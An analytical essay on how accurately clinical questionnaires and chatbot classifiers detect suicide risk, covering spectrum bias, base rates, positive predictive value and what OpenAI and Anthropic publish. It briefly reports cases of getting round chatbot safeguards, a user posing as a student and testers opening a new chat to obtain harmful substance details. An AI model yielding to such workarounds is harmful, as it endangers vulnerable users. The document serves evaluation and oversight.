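A test looks more accurate when the people in the study are easy to tell apart, a distortion called spectrum bias. Suppose researchers try a questionnaire on 100 patients in hospital after a suicide attempt and 100 healthy volunteers. Nearly all the patients will screen positive and nearly all the volunteers negative. The questionnaire may do much worse in a clinic where the people who aren't suicidal are depressed, exhausted or grieving, and some of those who are suicidal have told nobody. In *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models*, Corke, Mullin and colleagues (2021) found a pattern consistent with spectrum bias, in which studies that compared people who had died by suicide with selected controls reported stronger predictions than studies that followed a whole group of patients.

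Horowitz and colleagues found that the ASQ's specificity was 93.9% among patients who came to the emergency department with a medical complaint and 65.6% among those with a psychiatric complaint. It was lower in the psychiatric group because many distressed patients said yes to a question without reaching the SIQ's cut-off.

The headline specificity of 87.6% combines medical and psychiatric patients, so it depends on the mix of the two. About a third of the patients in the study had psychiatric complaints because the researchers deliberately recruited more of them, while the share in the departments themselves was below 5%. With a share of exactly 5%, the same results would give an overall specificity of about 93%, so the study's unusual mix lowered the figure. The sensitivity for medical patients is uncertain, even though the main aim was a questionnaire for them, because only 14 of the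 98 patients at risk were in that group. The ASQ found 13 of the 14, which is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from 66% to nearly 100%.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts and Suicide-Related Events Among Adolescents* (Brent, Horowitz and colleagues, 2023) gave the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) to 2,740 emergency patients aged 12 to 17 and followed up with them or their parents in interviews three months later. Of the 163 who had attempted suicide, 95.1% had screened positive. Specificity was 58.8% overall but 18.2% among patients with psychiatric complaints, so about four in five of the psychiatric patients who made no attempt had also screened positive. Among psychiatric patients, the ASQ distinguished those who would attempt suicide from the others only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.57, where 0.5 is chance). A longer computerized questionnaire, which picked an average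 of 11 questions from a pool of 72, had an AUROC of 0.72.

*Assessment of Selective and Universal Screening for Suicide Risk* (DeVylder, Ryan and colleagues, 2019) studied the ASQ in everyday use. Nurses at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave it to 15,003 patients aged 8 to 18. At first the protocol covered only those with behavioral or psychiatric problems, and later it covered nearly everyone aged 10 and over. The researchers then checked who came back within three months for a suicide-related reason. Although the four questions stayed the same, sensitivity fell from 84.6% in the first period to 60.0% in the second, while specificity rose from 70.3% to 92.7%. The lower sensitivity is based on few return visits, and the researchers had no data on patients who went to a different hospital.

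A chatbot operator could easily make its classifier look good in the same way, by testing it on crisis-line transcripts mixed with requests for recipes. An informative test needs to include users who are miserable, angry or writing about death but are not suicidal.

### What the C-SSRS has been compared with

The C-SSRS rates suicidal ideation at five levels, from wishing to be dead to intending to act on a specific plan, and records suicidal behavior separately. *A Review of Suicide Risk Assessment Tools and Their Measured Psychometric Properties* reports that the original scale had 100% sensitivity and specificity for classifying past suicide attempts.

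The developers got the 100% figure by comparing the C-SSRS with an older Columbia form from which they had adapted its definitions, and the same interviewers gave both to the same patients. Near-perfect agreement under those conditions is good evidence that the scale sorts the attempts people report into consistent categories, but it is weak evidence about attempts that people conceal and no evidence about attempts they will make later. The developers also tested prediction in 124 adolescents who had recently attempted suicide. Those whose worst lifetime ideation had been more severe had higher odds of another attempt in the following months.

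Independent studies of prediction have been less encouraging. The same review reports that the Korean version had a sensitivity of 58.6% and a specificity of 79.6% for suicide attempts. In the Swedish study by Lindh and colleagues, 165 of the 804 patients attempted or died by suicide within six months. A total score that the researchers calculated from the scale had an AUROC of 0.65, and one cut-off gave a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 54%. The narrow range of patients partly explains this result, because about 86% were already on the top two steps of the ladder, which could therefore hardly separate them.

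In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) tested how well the scale's short version predicts death by suicide. They used the national death register to follow 18,684 patients from Stockholm's psychiatric emergency department. The best cut-off was having thought about a method. For suicide within a week, it had a specificity of 75.6% and a sensitivity of 56.5%. Sensitivity fell to 41.4% for suicide within a year. The positive predictive value, the share of patients flagged who died by suicide, was never above 1.2%.

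The published confidence interval for the one-week sensitivity, 53.7% to 59.2%, is far too narrow for 13 deaths. Seven of the 13 patients who died by suicide in that week had scored above the cut-off, and the usual exact method gives an interval of about 25% to 81% for seven out of 13. About a fifth of all patients in the study also had at least one missing rating. They differed from the rest; for example, they were more likely to have a psychotic disorder or a substance use disorder. The researchers estimated the missing ratings statistically, assuming that they followed the same patterns as the recorded ones.

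| Questionnaire and study | Patients | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQ, Horowitz and colleagues | 524, aged 10–21 | SIQ at the same visit | 96.9% | 87.6% |
| ASQ, Urdu-language validation | 300, aged 15–45 | Clinician's assessment | 94.2% | 73.9% |
| ASQ, Brent and colleagues | 2,740, aged 12–17 | Suicide attempt within 3 months | 95.1% | 58.8% |
| ASQ, DeVylder and colleagues | 15,003, aged 8–18 | Suicide-related return visit within 3 months | 76.5% | 85.1% |
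| C-SSRS total score, Lindh and colleagues | 804 adults after self-harm | Attempt or suicide within 6 months | 69% | 54% |
| C-SSRS Screen, Bjureberg and colleagues | 18,684 psychiatric emergency patients | Suicide within 1 year | 41.4% | 75.6% |

The same questionnaire can have a sensitivity near 97% or well below 80%, depending on whom it was tested on and what counted as a true case. An operator that cited a sensitivity for the ASQ would have to state both.

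### Item 9 of the PHQ-9

The PHQ-9 is a well-validated nine-question depression questionnaire. Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001), in *The PHQ-9*, compared it with interviews by mental health professionals for 580 patients and found that a total score of 10 or more had a sensitivity and specificity of 88% for major depression. Because that result applies to the total score and a diagnosis of depression, separate studies were needed to test whether a single answer indicates suicide risk.

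The best-known validation study is *Does Response on the PHQ-9 Depression Questionnaire Predict Subsequent Suicide Attempt or Suicide Death?* by Simon, Rutter and colleagues (2013). They linked the answers of 84,418 outpatients in an American health system to later medical records and death certificates. About 0.4% of people who answered "not at all" to item 9 attempted suicide within a year, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day". For death by suicide, the figures were 0.03% and 0.3%. The answer clearly helps predict risk, since both rates were about ten times as high at the top of the scale as at the bottom.

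Far more people answer "not at all" to the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts than report having them, and a small risk in a very large group can produce most of the deaths. *Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide Among VA Patients?* (Louzon, Bossarte and colleagues, 2016) examined the records of more than 400,000 patients of the US veterans' health service. About seven in ten of those who died by suicide had answered "not at all".

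### How far ideation predicts death

The results for item 9 are typical. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) combined 71 estimates of how well expressed ideation predicts later suicide. The pooled sensitivity was 41% and the specificity 86%, so roughly six in ten of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Outside psychiatric care, the sensitivity was 22%. The PPV was 3.9% among psychiatric patients and 0.3% among other people. Results varied widely between studies, and many studies followed people for years, during which those who were not suicidal at the assessment could have become so.

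Long follow-up can't be the whole explanation, though. *Suicidal ideation is insensitive to suicide risk after emergency department discharge* (2021) followed adults for a year after an emergency department visit where they were screened with the C-SSRS. According to the Academy of Consultation-Liaison Psychiatry, which gave the study an award, roughly one in 300 patients who screened positive died by suicide within 90 days, and patients who screened negative accounted for most of the suicides. An editorial quoted by JournalFeed, a service that summarizes emergency medicine research, put their share at 73%.

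Some of these people probably concealed what they were thinking. In Lindh and colleagues' study, 12 patients who had just attempted suicide denied any suicidal ideation in the past month. At Johns Hopkins, 150 of the 1,162 young people who came in because of suicidal thoughts or behavior (13%) screened negative during the same visit. (DeVylder and colleagues give 14.8%, but they divided 150 by the number who screened positive.) The researchers suggest that some no longer had the thoughts when the nurse asked, and that others chose not to talk about them. Parents were present at some of the screenings, which probably discouraged some patients from disclosing suicidal thoughts.

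In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells clinicians not to use risk assessment tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who should be offered treatment or sent home. The reasons are that the tools have poor accuracy and that a low score could keep someone from getting care they need. NICE wants assessments to focus on the person's needs and safety instead. Several earlier reviews had reached similar conclusions, including one, quoted by Corke and colleagues, which found that the scales "are not clinically useful".

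Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, think this kind of criticism is outdated. They argue that critics judge tools by sensitivity and PPV at one cut-off, when the right cut-off depends on what a clinician will do with the result. A low PPV may be acceptable if the response is harmless and helps people in other ways. They prefer tools that estimate a probability, and want researchers to test calibration and whether decisions improve. Fazel helped develop such a tool, so he has a stake in the argument, but the point about cut-offs is right. He and Seyedsalehi also concede that they know of no study testing whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

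Their argument is stronger for people who screen positive than for people who screen negative. Offering a phone call to 100 people may be well worth it even if only one is in serious danger. It is harder to justify treating people who screen negative as safe, since they account for about half of those who die, and this is the use that worries NICE. Bjureberg and colleagues take a middle position. They recommend the C-SSRS Screen for opening a conversation about suicide and deciding whom to assess more fully, but warn clinicians never to dismiss a patient as low risk because of the score.

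### What changes when nobody asks

All of these studies began with someone asking a patient a fixed question. A chatbot user is usually responding to the chatbot, whose replies vary between conversations, so two equally suicidal users may get very different opportunities to mention suicidal thoughts.

In the study by Brent and colleagues, a patient who left an ASQ question blank screened positive, on the reasoning that somebody who won't answer may have something to hide, but a chatbot user who avoids the subject gets a low risk score.

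Missing information is harder still to handle. About three-quarters of the adolescents who went on to attempt suicide in that study had reported an earlier attempt on the ASQ, but many chatbot users will never mention an earlier attempt. An LLM that fills in the ASQ from a transcript must enter either "no" or "unknown" for them. If "unknown" counts as positive, as a blank does on the paper form, nearly every user will screen positive, but if it counts as "no", the LLM has in effect dropped one of the four questions.

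Consent differs too. Horowitz and colleagues obtained written consent from patients or their parents, and 274 of the 803 eligible patients declined to take part, 22 of them because they objected to the questions. At Johns Hopkins the screening was routine and needed no consent form, but patients knew that a nurse was asking about suicide and could decline to answer. A chatbot user may not know about the assessment at all, so the classifier can score people who would have refused a questionnaire. The clinical studies have no results for such people and can't show how accurate their scores are.

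A classifier that infers risk from conversation could in principle find some of the people whom questionnaires miss, since someone who says "no" to a nurse may reveal a good deal over months of talking to a chatbot. But *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* notes that stigma keeps many patients from volunteering suicidal thoughts. A questionnaire can bring out those thoughts by asking about them.

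DeVylder and colleagues compared the ASQ with the reason each patient had given for coming to the hospital. More than half of the patients who screened positive, 1,229 of 2,241, had come for some other reason. As a predictor of a suicide-related return visit, the patient's stated reason had a sensitivity of 48.5% and a specificity of 92.4%, against 76.5% and 85.1% for the ASQ. A long conversation contains much more information than a single recorded reason, so a good classifier should predict better than the stated reason does. An operator would have to show whether it could match the ASQ's four direct questions.

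The most direct test is to compare a model's inferences about people with their own answers to a questionnaire. *Overview of eRisk 2019* (Losada, Crestani and Parapar, 2019) describes a small test of this kind for depression. Twenty social media users filled in a standard 21-question inventory, which includes a question about suicidal thoughts, and research teams tried to predict each answer from the users' posts. The best system predicted about two in five answers exactly, on questions that mostly offered four choices. Those systems predate current LLMs, which would probably do better, and 20 people are too few to draw conclusions about suicidal ideation in particular.

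An operator could run the same kind of test on its own service by inviting a random sample of users, flagged and unflagged, to answer the ASQ or speak to a clinician. It would need to test a great many unflagged users to find a few who were suicidal. A third of eligible patients declined to join Horowitz and colleagues' study when asked at the bedside, and users would probably refuse an on-screen invitation much more often.

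## What chatbot developers test and publish, and what outsiders have found

Chatbot developers usually test a classifier on labelled text, which is quick enough to repeat for every new version of the model. They seldom compare its results with what a person says in an interview. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly publish scores for their chatbots' replies, so much of the public evidence on detection comes from outsiders.

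### How developers build and score a classifier

Developers usually start with a written policy that defines each category and settles borderline cases, such as whether a song lyric about suicide counts. People or an LLM label thousands of examples according to the policy. The developers train the classifier on most of these examples and hold back the rest to test it on text it has not seen. After release, they study its mistakes on live traffic, add some of them to the training data and adjust the threshold. OpenAI's original moderation model, from 2022, is an early example. According to *RSafe* (2025), a paper on a newer kind of safety classifier, OpenAI trained it on more than 150,000 labelled samples, some from real traffic and some synthetic.

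That model's area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for self-harm was 0.807. The curve plots precision against recall at every possible threshold, and AUPRC is roughly the average precision along it. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Calculating AUPRC requires the classifier's scores, but some commercial products return only a verdict. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for safety classifiers, therefore uses recall, F1 and the false positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity.

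Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta that anyone can download, has a category for suicide and self-harm. It dates from 2024, but researchers still use it for comparison, as in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). *RSafe* reports that Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 0.939, an AUPRC of 0.985 and a false positive rate of 4% on Meta's internal English test. These figures combine every kind of unsafe content, so its results for self-harm alone could be better or worse.

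### How a test set full of true cases hides false alarms

The figures for Llama Guard 3 imply that unsafe examples made up a large share of the test set, at least about 24%. If the classifier caught every unsafe example and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones, its F1 would be 2p / (2p + 0.04(1 − p)), where p is the unsafe share. This equals 0.939 when p is about 0.24. If the classifier missed some unsafe examples, the share must have been higher.

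If 30% of 1,000 test examples were unsafe, the classifier could have caught 291 of the 300 unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 28 of the 700 safe ones, which gives an F1 of 0.94 and a PPV of 91%. In a million messages with 1,000 true cases, a classifier with the same sensitivity and specificity would catch 970 of them and wrongly flag 39,960 harmless messages. Its PPV would be 2.4% and its F1 0.05. The test would have produced only 28 false alarms because it contained only 700 safe examples.

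A small set of harmless examples also can't establish that false alarms are rare. If a classifier made no mistakes on 700 of them, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.4%, or about 4,000 false alarms per million harmless messages. AUPRC has the same weakness as F1, since a classifier that assigns scores at random gets an AUPRC equal to the share of positives. An AUPRC of 0.8 is therefore impressive if 1% of the examples are positive but poor if 75% are.

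Developers need many true cases to measure sensitivity, so it makes sense to fill a test set with them. They can measure specificity separately, on a large sample of ordinary conversations. A single F1 score from a test set filled with true cases, reported without the share of positives, is of little use for predicting how the classifier would behave in a chatbot.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

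California law requires operators to post details of their suicide protocols on their websites. In its protocol, Anthropic calls its approach "evidence-based" and lists its evidence-based methods as in-house expertise, consultation with outside partners, evidence-based frameworks and best practices in trust and safety. These may all have improved the classifier, but none of them is a test of it. Anthropic also says that its detection systems are "regularly evaluated and updated", but does not explain there how it evaluates them or what it found. It refers readers to its December 2025 post, which contains the reply scores for Claude.

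Anthropic tested Claude on single messages using three groups of synthetic prompts: clearly dangerous requests, harmless ones such as questions about prevention research, and ambiguous ones such as fiction or indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5's score of 98.6% covers only the clearly dangerous requests. The model refused 0.075% of the harmless ones. The post gives no score for the ambiguous prompts, where a classifier would also have the most trouble. The clearly dangerous requests are so easy that they barely distinguish a good model from a mediocre one. Opus 4.1, an older model, scored 97.2% on them but responded appropriately in only 56% of the longer conversations, compared with 86% for Opus 4.5.

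Reply scores also go out of date with each new model. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the safety report published with the models, described some regressions in how they responded to users who discussed suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed the regressions by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude gets before each conversation. The tests in the December post ran without those instructions, so they measured slightly different behavior from what Claude.ai users see.

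An automated grader produced OpenAI's 91% compliance score on more than 1,000 conversations that the company chose because they were likely to draw bad replies. An earlier version of GPT-5 scored 77% on them. OpenAI warns that error rates on such a set are not representative of ordinary traffic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* has a similar measure, called "self-harm/intent", which rose from 0.874 to 0.933 between the August and October versions of GPT-5. This measure scores the chatbot's replies, but readers could easily mistake it for the accuracy of OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has a category with the same name.

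OpenAI also estimates that its updates reduced the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual use. The company had to find the relevant conversations to make this estimate, and it probably left out replies in any conversations its systems missed. The estimate therefore depends on how well those systems detect such conversations, which OpenAI has not published. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall, but it gives no figure for either.

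Its later publications have the same gap. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health but gives no results. NeuronFeed reports that the "safety summaries" that carry context from one conversation to another scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. Those scores cover only summaries that the system wrote, so they don't measure how often it failed to write one when it should have.

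Some smaller companies have been more forthcoming. The Sword Health researchers published their detector's sensitivity and specificity, though they tested it on simulated conversations, and Slingshot AI's researchers audited Ash's live service. Operators have no outside standard for what to publish. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found no consensus standards for identifying a crisis, and several of the studies it covered had no way to identify one.

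A chatbot that replies well to a suicidal user has presumably detected the risk, so reply scores are some evidence of what the underlying model can detect. They are weak evidence about the classifier, which at Anthropic is a separate, smaller model. A model that detects the risk may also still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs messages from people disclosing suicidal ideation or self-harm, sometimes adding a note that the message expressed suicidal ideation. With the note, the models engaged with the user more often and refused less, but their replies weren't reliably safer and were sometimes riskier. In *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, Nix (2026) reported on research in which chatbots were good at detecting distress but frequently failed to refer users to resources.

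### Outside tests of OpenAI's moderation classifier

OpenAI lets anyone use its moderation classifier, so outsiders can test it. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) ran it on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Kim, a psychiatrist, had sorted the posts into four levels based on the C-SSRS. He put 127 at the lowest level (indirect mentions of suicide with no sign of personal risk), 54 at the second (passive ideation or serious distress), 123 at the third (active ideation with signs such as a chosen method) and 212 at the highest (a past or imminent attempt, or an acute crisis).

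The researchers scored each method on high-risk F1 and macro F1. High-risk F1 measures only how well a method separates the top two levels from the bottom two. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all four levels, so the small second level counts as much as the large fourth one. The first row of the table shows what an imaginary program would score if it put every post at the highest level, calculated from the label counts.

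| Method | High-risk F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every post at the highest level | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Word frequencies with logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o with a clinical prompt | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with a clinical prompt | 0.84 | 0.56 |

An F1 of 0.86 is only 0.07 higher than the imaginary program gets by labeling every post high-risk. That program scores 0.79 because about 65% of the posts were high-risk. GPT-4o scores lower than the program on this measure, even though it distinguishes the four levels better than OpenAI's classifier does. The simple word-frequency model, which the researchers trained on the other posts in the same collection, matches the classifier on both measures.

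Krishnan and colleagues conclude that the classifier is unsuitable for measuring how severe a user's risk is. It rated too many posts at the highest level, including 69 of the 123 that belonged at the third level. This matters more if an operator would call emergency services based on the score than if it shows everybody the same banner. OpenAI did not design the classifier to output these levels, and the researchers set the cut-offs between them by hand. Kim wrote the clinical prompt, the definitions and the labels, so the prompted models may have scored higher partly because their instructions came from the same person whose labels they were scored against.

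The test can't measure how often the classifier would flag an ordinary conversation, because every post came from a forum about suicide. A clinician wrote a second test set of 405 single sentences, including some unrelated to self-harm. On that set the classifier's high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, because it rated too many lower-risk sentences as high-risk.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* found the opposite fault in the same product when it used the classifier to screen dangerous medical questions, many of them worded to hide their purpose. The classifier blocked only 46% of the dangerous questions and almost none of the harmless ones. The questions weren't specifically about suicide, so the 46% doesn't estimate the classifier's sensitivity to suicidal users. But an operator that adopted the classifier because of its low false alarm rate in one test could see a higher rate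 in another.

### Passive ideation

Every method that Krishnan and colleagues tried did worst on the second level, which covers passive ideation such as wishing not to exist, with F1 scores from 0 to 0.32. The researchers blame the small number of posts and the difficulty of telling passive ideation from general distress from text alone. Low scores at this level don't always mean missed cases, because a classifier can also rate a post too high. OpenAI's classifier put 21 of the 54 posts at the highest level, and a banner would have appeared for all 21.

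Recent chatbots can recognize at least some indirect statements of suicidal thinking. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), an LLM played a teenage girl who began by writing that everyone would be better off without her. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately asked whether she was having thoughts of ending her life, and the researchers judged that GPT-5.5 had also recognized the risk. Grok 4.3 gave crisis lines in its twentieth reply but validated the girl's suicidal thoughts in the same message. These are single examples from one run, with no error rate, and they involve the chatbots themselves rather than separate classifiers. Still, they make it harder for an operator to argue that current technology can't detect passive ideation. If the chatbot detects risks that the classifier misses, the operator could use a model more like the chatbot for detection, at a higher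 cost per message.

Whether a missed passive suicidal thought counts as an error depends on the labelling rules. Stamatis and colleagues counted "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" as suicidal ideation only if other warning signs accompanied it, and gave "Sometimes I don't want to be here anymore" as an example of ordinary distress. On the C-SSRS, a wish to be dead or not wake up is the first level of ideation. A classifier that ignored the first sentence could therefore be correct under Stamatis and colleagues' rules but wrong under the C-SSRS. An operator that reports a sensitivity needs to state how it treated passive thoughts, and preferably give a separate figure for them.

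### Banners and alerts in running products

Outsiders usually can't see an operator's classifier, but they can see whether a banner appears. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, within days of its launch in January 2026 (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote seven cases of patients with suicidal ideation, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They submitted each of the 14 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether somebody had played down the problem, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as cost.

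The crisis banner, which links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes. It never appeared in 160 attempts with the other ten. For a 27-year-old patient who had thought about taking an overdose, the banner appeared all 16 times when the message contained only symptoms and history, but never when it also contained normal test results. Normal blood tests don't make suicidal thoughts any less dangerous. Perhaps the classifier missed the risk because the results made the message more like a routine medical question.

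ChatGPT's written replies to this patient were more consistent than the banner. In both versions, it always recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the researchers had accepted in advance as reasonable. The model that wrote the replies had evidently detected the danger, but whatever controlled the banner had not, so an evaluation of the replies alone would have missed the fault.

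Ramaswamy and colleagues also describe the banner as inverted relative to clinical severity, because it appeared for only one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind. It appeared for three of the other eight. If four banners were assigned at random to the 14 vignettes, those six would get one or none about 40% of the time, so the evidence for an inverted pattern is weak. The evidence that the banner was unreliable is much stronger, because adding irrelevant test results removed it every time.

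The study doesn't give a usable sensitivity for ChatGPT Health. The 16 submissions of each vignette were nearly identical, so the effective sample size is closer to 14 than to 224. Even if the 14 vignettes were independent and typical of real users, a result of four out of 14 would be compatible with a true rate from 8% to 58%. Every message also asked for one of four levels of urgency, which few real users would do. The banner analysis covered only patients with suicidal ideation, so it can't measure false alarms. OpenAI may also have changed the system since the study.

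Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* covers more messages. The group, which campaigns for children's safety online, tested over 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to give a crisis referral in more than a quarter of the cases where the testers thought one was warranted, across several mental health conditions. The testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent got an alert. They got alerts only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. (Common Sense Media discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it tests.)

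OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Axios that much of the alert testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Common Sense Media infers from the same pattern that alerts depend more on an account's history than on what the teenager says. Both explanations predict alerts on old accounts but not on new ones. A tester could distinguish between them by linking a new account, waiting a few days and then sending the most serious messages, which should trigger an alert if OpenAI is right.

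OpenAI responded to the finding about missed referrals by saying that its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. That figure, like the referral counts that California collects, can rise even if detection doesn't improve. To rebut the finding, OpenAI would have to publish the share of warranted referrals that it made and explain how it decided which referrals were warranted.

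Common Sense Media's *Claude*, an assessment of Anthropic's chatbot, was more favorable about detection. When testers signalled self-harm or a crisis, Claude displayed a panel for calling or texting 988. But testers who had shown signs of suicidal ideation could open a new chat and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had refused to give them in the old one. A classifier could get a perfect score when tested on separate conversations without fixing this problem.

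### What operators have reason to withhold

An operator that published its threshold or the phrases its classifier fails to flag would help users who try to get around safeguards, as Django Ellenhorn did when he posed as a student. Test examples also become less useful once they are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without improving detection. Publishing examples from real people also raises privacy concerns. Krishnan and colleagues restrict access to their collection of Reddit posts, while Ramaswamy and colleagues, whose patients were invented, put all their vignettes and ChatGPT's responses online.

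These arguments justify withholding the examples and the settings, but not the overall sensitivity and specificity, the number of true cases and non-cases in the test, or a description of who labelled them and how. Knowing that a classifier catches 85% of cases doesn't help anyone evade it. It is harder to decide whether to publish separate figures for fiction or for passive ideation, because a low figure would suggest a way to evade the classifier. An operator could give those figures to a regulator or an outside auditor.

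Liability may be a stronger deterrent to publishing results than any of this. An operator that published a sensitivity of 85% would be conceding that it misses about one true case in seven, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote the figure. The lawyer could do much less with a statement that the operator's systems are "regularly evaluated". As long as publishing a figure carries more legal risk than a general description, companies with good classifiers have little reason to prove publicly that they work.

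## How rarity limits what a flag can mean

Even if an operator published its classifier's sensitivity and specificity, readers couldn't tell how often a flag is right without also knowing the base rate, the share of conversations that are true cases. The imaginary classifier's flags were 60% correct when 20 of every 100 conversations were true cases. If only 15 of every 10,000 were, less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

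### From the base rate to the PPV

Let p be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, and suppose that N people use the chatbot. Then Np of them are true cases, and the classifier flags Se × Np of those. The other N(1 − p) are non-cases, and it wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × N(1 − p) of them. PPV is the number of correctly flagged users divided by the number of all flagged users. N cancels, which leaves the formula that *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives for medical tests:

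PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p))

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which can serve as the base rate. The company didn't give its total number of users in that post, but Moore, reporting for the British radio station LBC, cites its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a figure of about 800 million a week. That makes 1.2 million true cases and 798.8 million other users. A classifier with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95% would correctly flag 1.14 million people and wrongly flag about 40 million. Its PPV would be 1.14 / 41.08, or 2.8%.

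The table keeps sensitivity at 95% and varies specificity. The last column is for a hypothetical service used by people in distress, where one user in fifty is a true case.

| Specificity | Users wrongly flagged, of 800 million | PPV at a base rate of 0.15% | PPV at a base rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 39.9 million | 2.8% | 27.9% |
| 99% | 8.0 million | 12.5% | 66.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.8 million | 58.8% | 95.1% |
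| 99.99% | 0.08 million | 93.5% | 99.5% |

Better sensitivity would hardly help. If specificity stayed at 95%, a classifier that caught all 1.2 million true cases would still have a PPV of 2.9%. A classifier whose flags would be mostly wrong in a general-purpose chatbot could have a respectable PPV in a mental-health app, so a PPV measured on one service can't be assumed to hold on another.

Since that estimate, ChatGPT has grown to more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news item that cites Bloomberg. Growth alone doesn't change the PPV, but at 95% specificity it raises the number of people wrongly flagged to about 60 million a week. Showing that many people an unnecessary banner may be tolerable, but calling the police on them would not be.

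Rarity also means that a useless classifier can score well on some measures. A classifier that never flagged anybody would have an overall accuracy and a negative predictive value of 99.85%, making it more accurate overall than the classifier with 95% sensitivity and specificity. So an operator that advertises "99.8% accuracy" on ordinary traffic may have a classifier that detects nothing.

### How good a classifier would have to be

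The same calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that the user is a true case by the positive likelihood ratio, Se / (1 − Sp). A base rate of 0.15% means odds of about 1 to 666. With sensitivity and specificity at 95%, the likelihood ratio is 19, so a flag raises the odds to 19 to 666, a probability of 2.8%, as before. For half of the flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 666, which at 95% sensitivity requires a false positive rate of about 0.14%. As a rule of thumb, most flags are wrong unless the false positive rate is lower than the base rate.

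This is why some operators use two classifiers in a row, as Slingshot AI does for Ash. If both had a sensitivity and specificity of 95% and made their errors independently, a flag from the first would raise the probability of a true case from 0.15% to 2.8%, and a flag from the second would raise it to 35%. The pair would catch about 90% of true cases instead of 95%. Two models that process the same text probably share many errors, though, which would make the second flag weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. For example, both could flag a convincing suicide note in a novel.

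### Errors add up over many messages

The specificity in the table is per user per week, but many classifiers score single messages, so a user's chance of a false flag grows with each message. At a specificity of 99.9% per message, a user who sends 100 harmless messages in a week has a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. If every user sent 100 messages a week, specificity per user would be 90.5%, and the PPV would fall from 59% to 1.5% even with a sensitivity of 95% per user. Over a year at the same rate, a user's chance of at least one false flag is above 99%.

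To reach 99.9% per user, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.999% per message, or one false alarm in 100,000 harmless messages.

False flags cluster on certain users rather than occurring independently. A novelist who writes about a character's suicide all week may set off the classifier thirty times, while someone who asks only about spreadsheets never does. For a given error rate, clustering means fewer users get a false flag. If each user sends 100 messages and 0.1% of messages are falsely flagged, the share of users with a false flag could be anywhere from 0.1%, if every error fell on the same few people, to 10%, if no one got more than one. An operator can count the separate users its classifier flags and have reviewers check a sample of them, instead of assuming independence.

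Running detectors for several kinds of risk also adds false flags. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some users in more than one group. If a detector for psychosis or mania had 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

### A base rate that comes from a classifier

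All these calculations treat 0.15% as the true base rate, but OpenAI had to detect the conversations to count them, and any detection system makes errors. The company called its figures "our current best estimates" and warned that they might "change materially" as its definitions, measurement methods and users' behavior changed. It also noted that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the result.

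In its footnote on false positives, the company compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. For example, a test with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would flag about ten healthy people for each sick one, so the number of positive results would be about eleven times the number of people with the disease.

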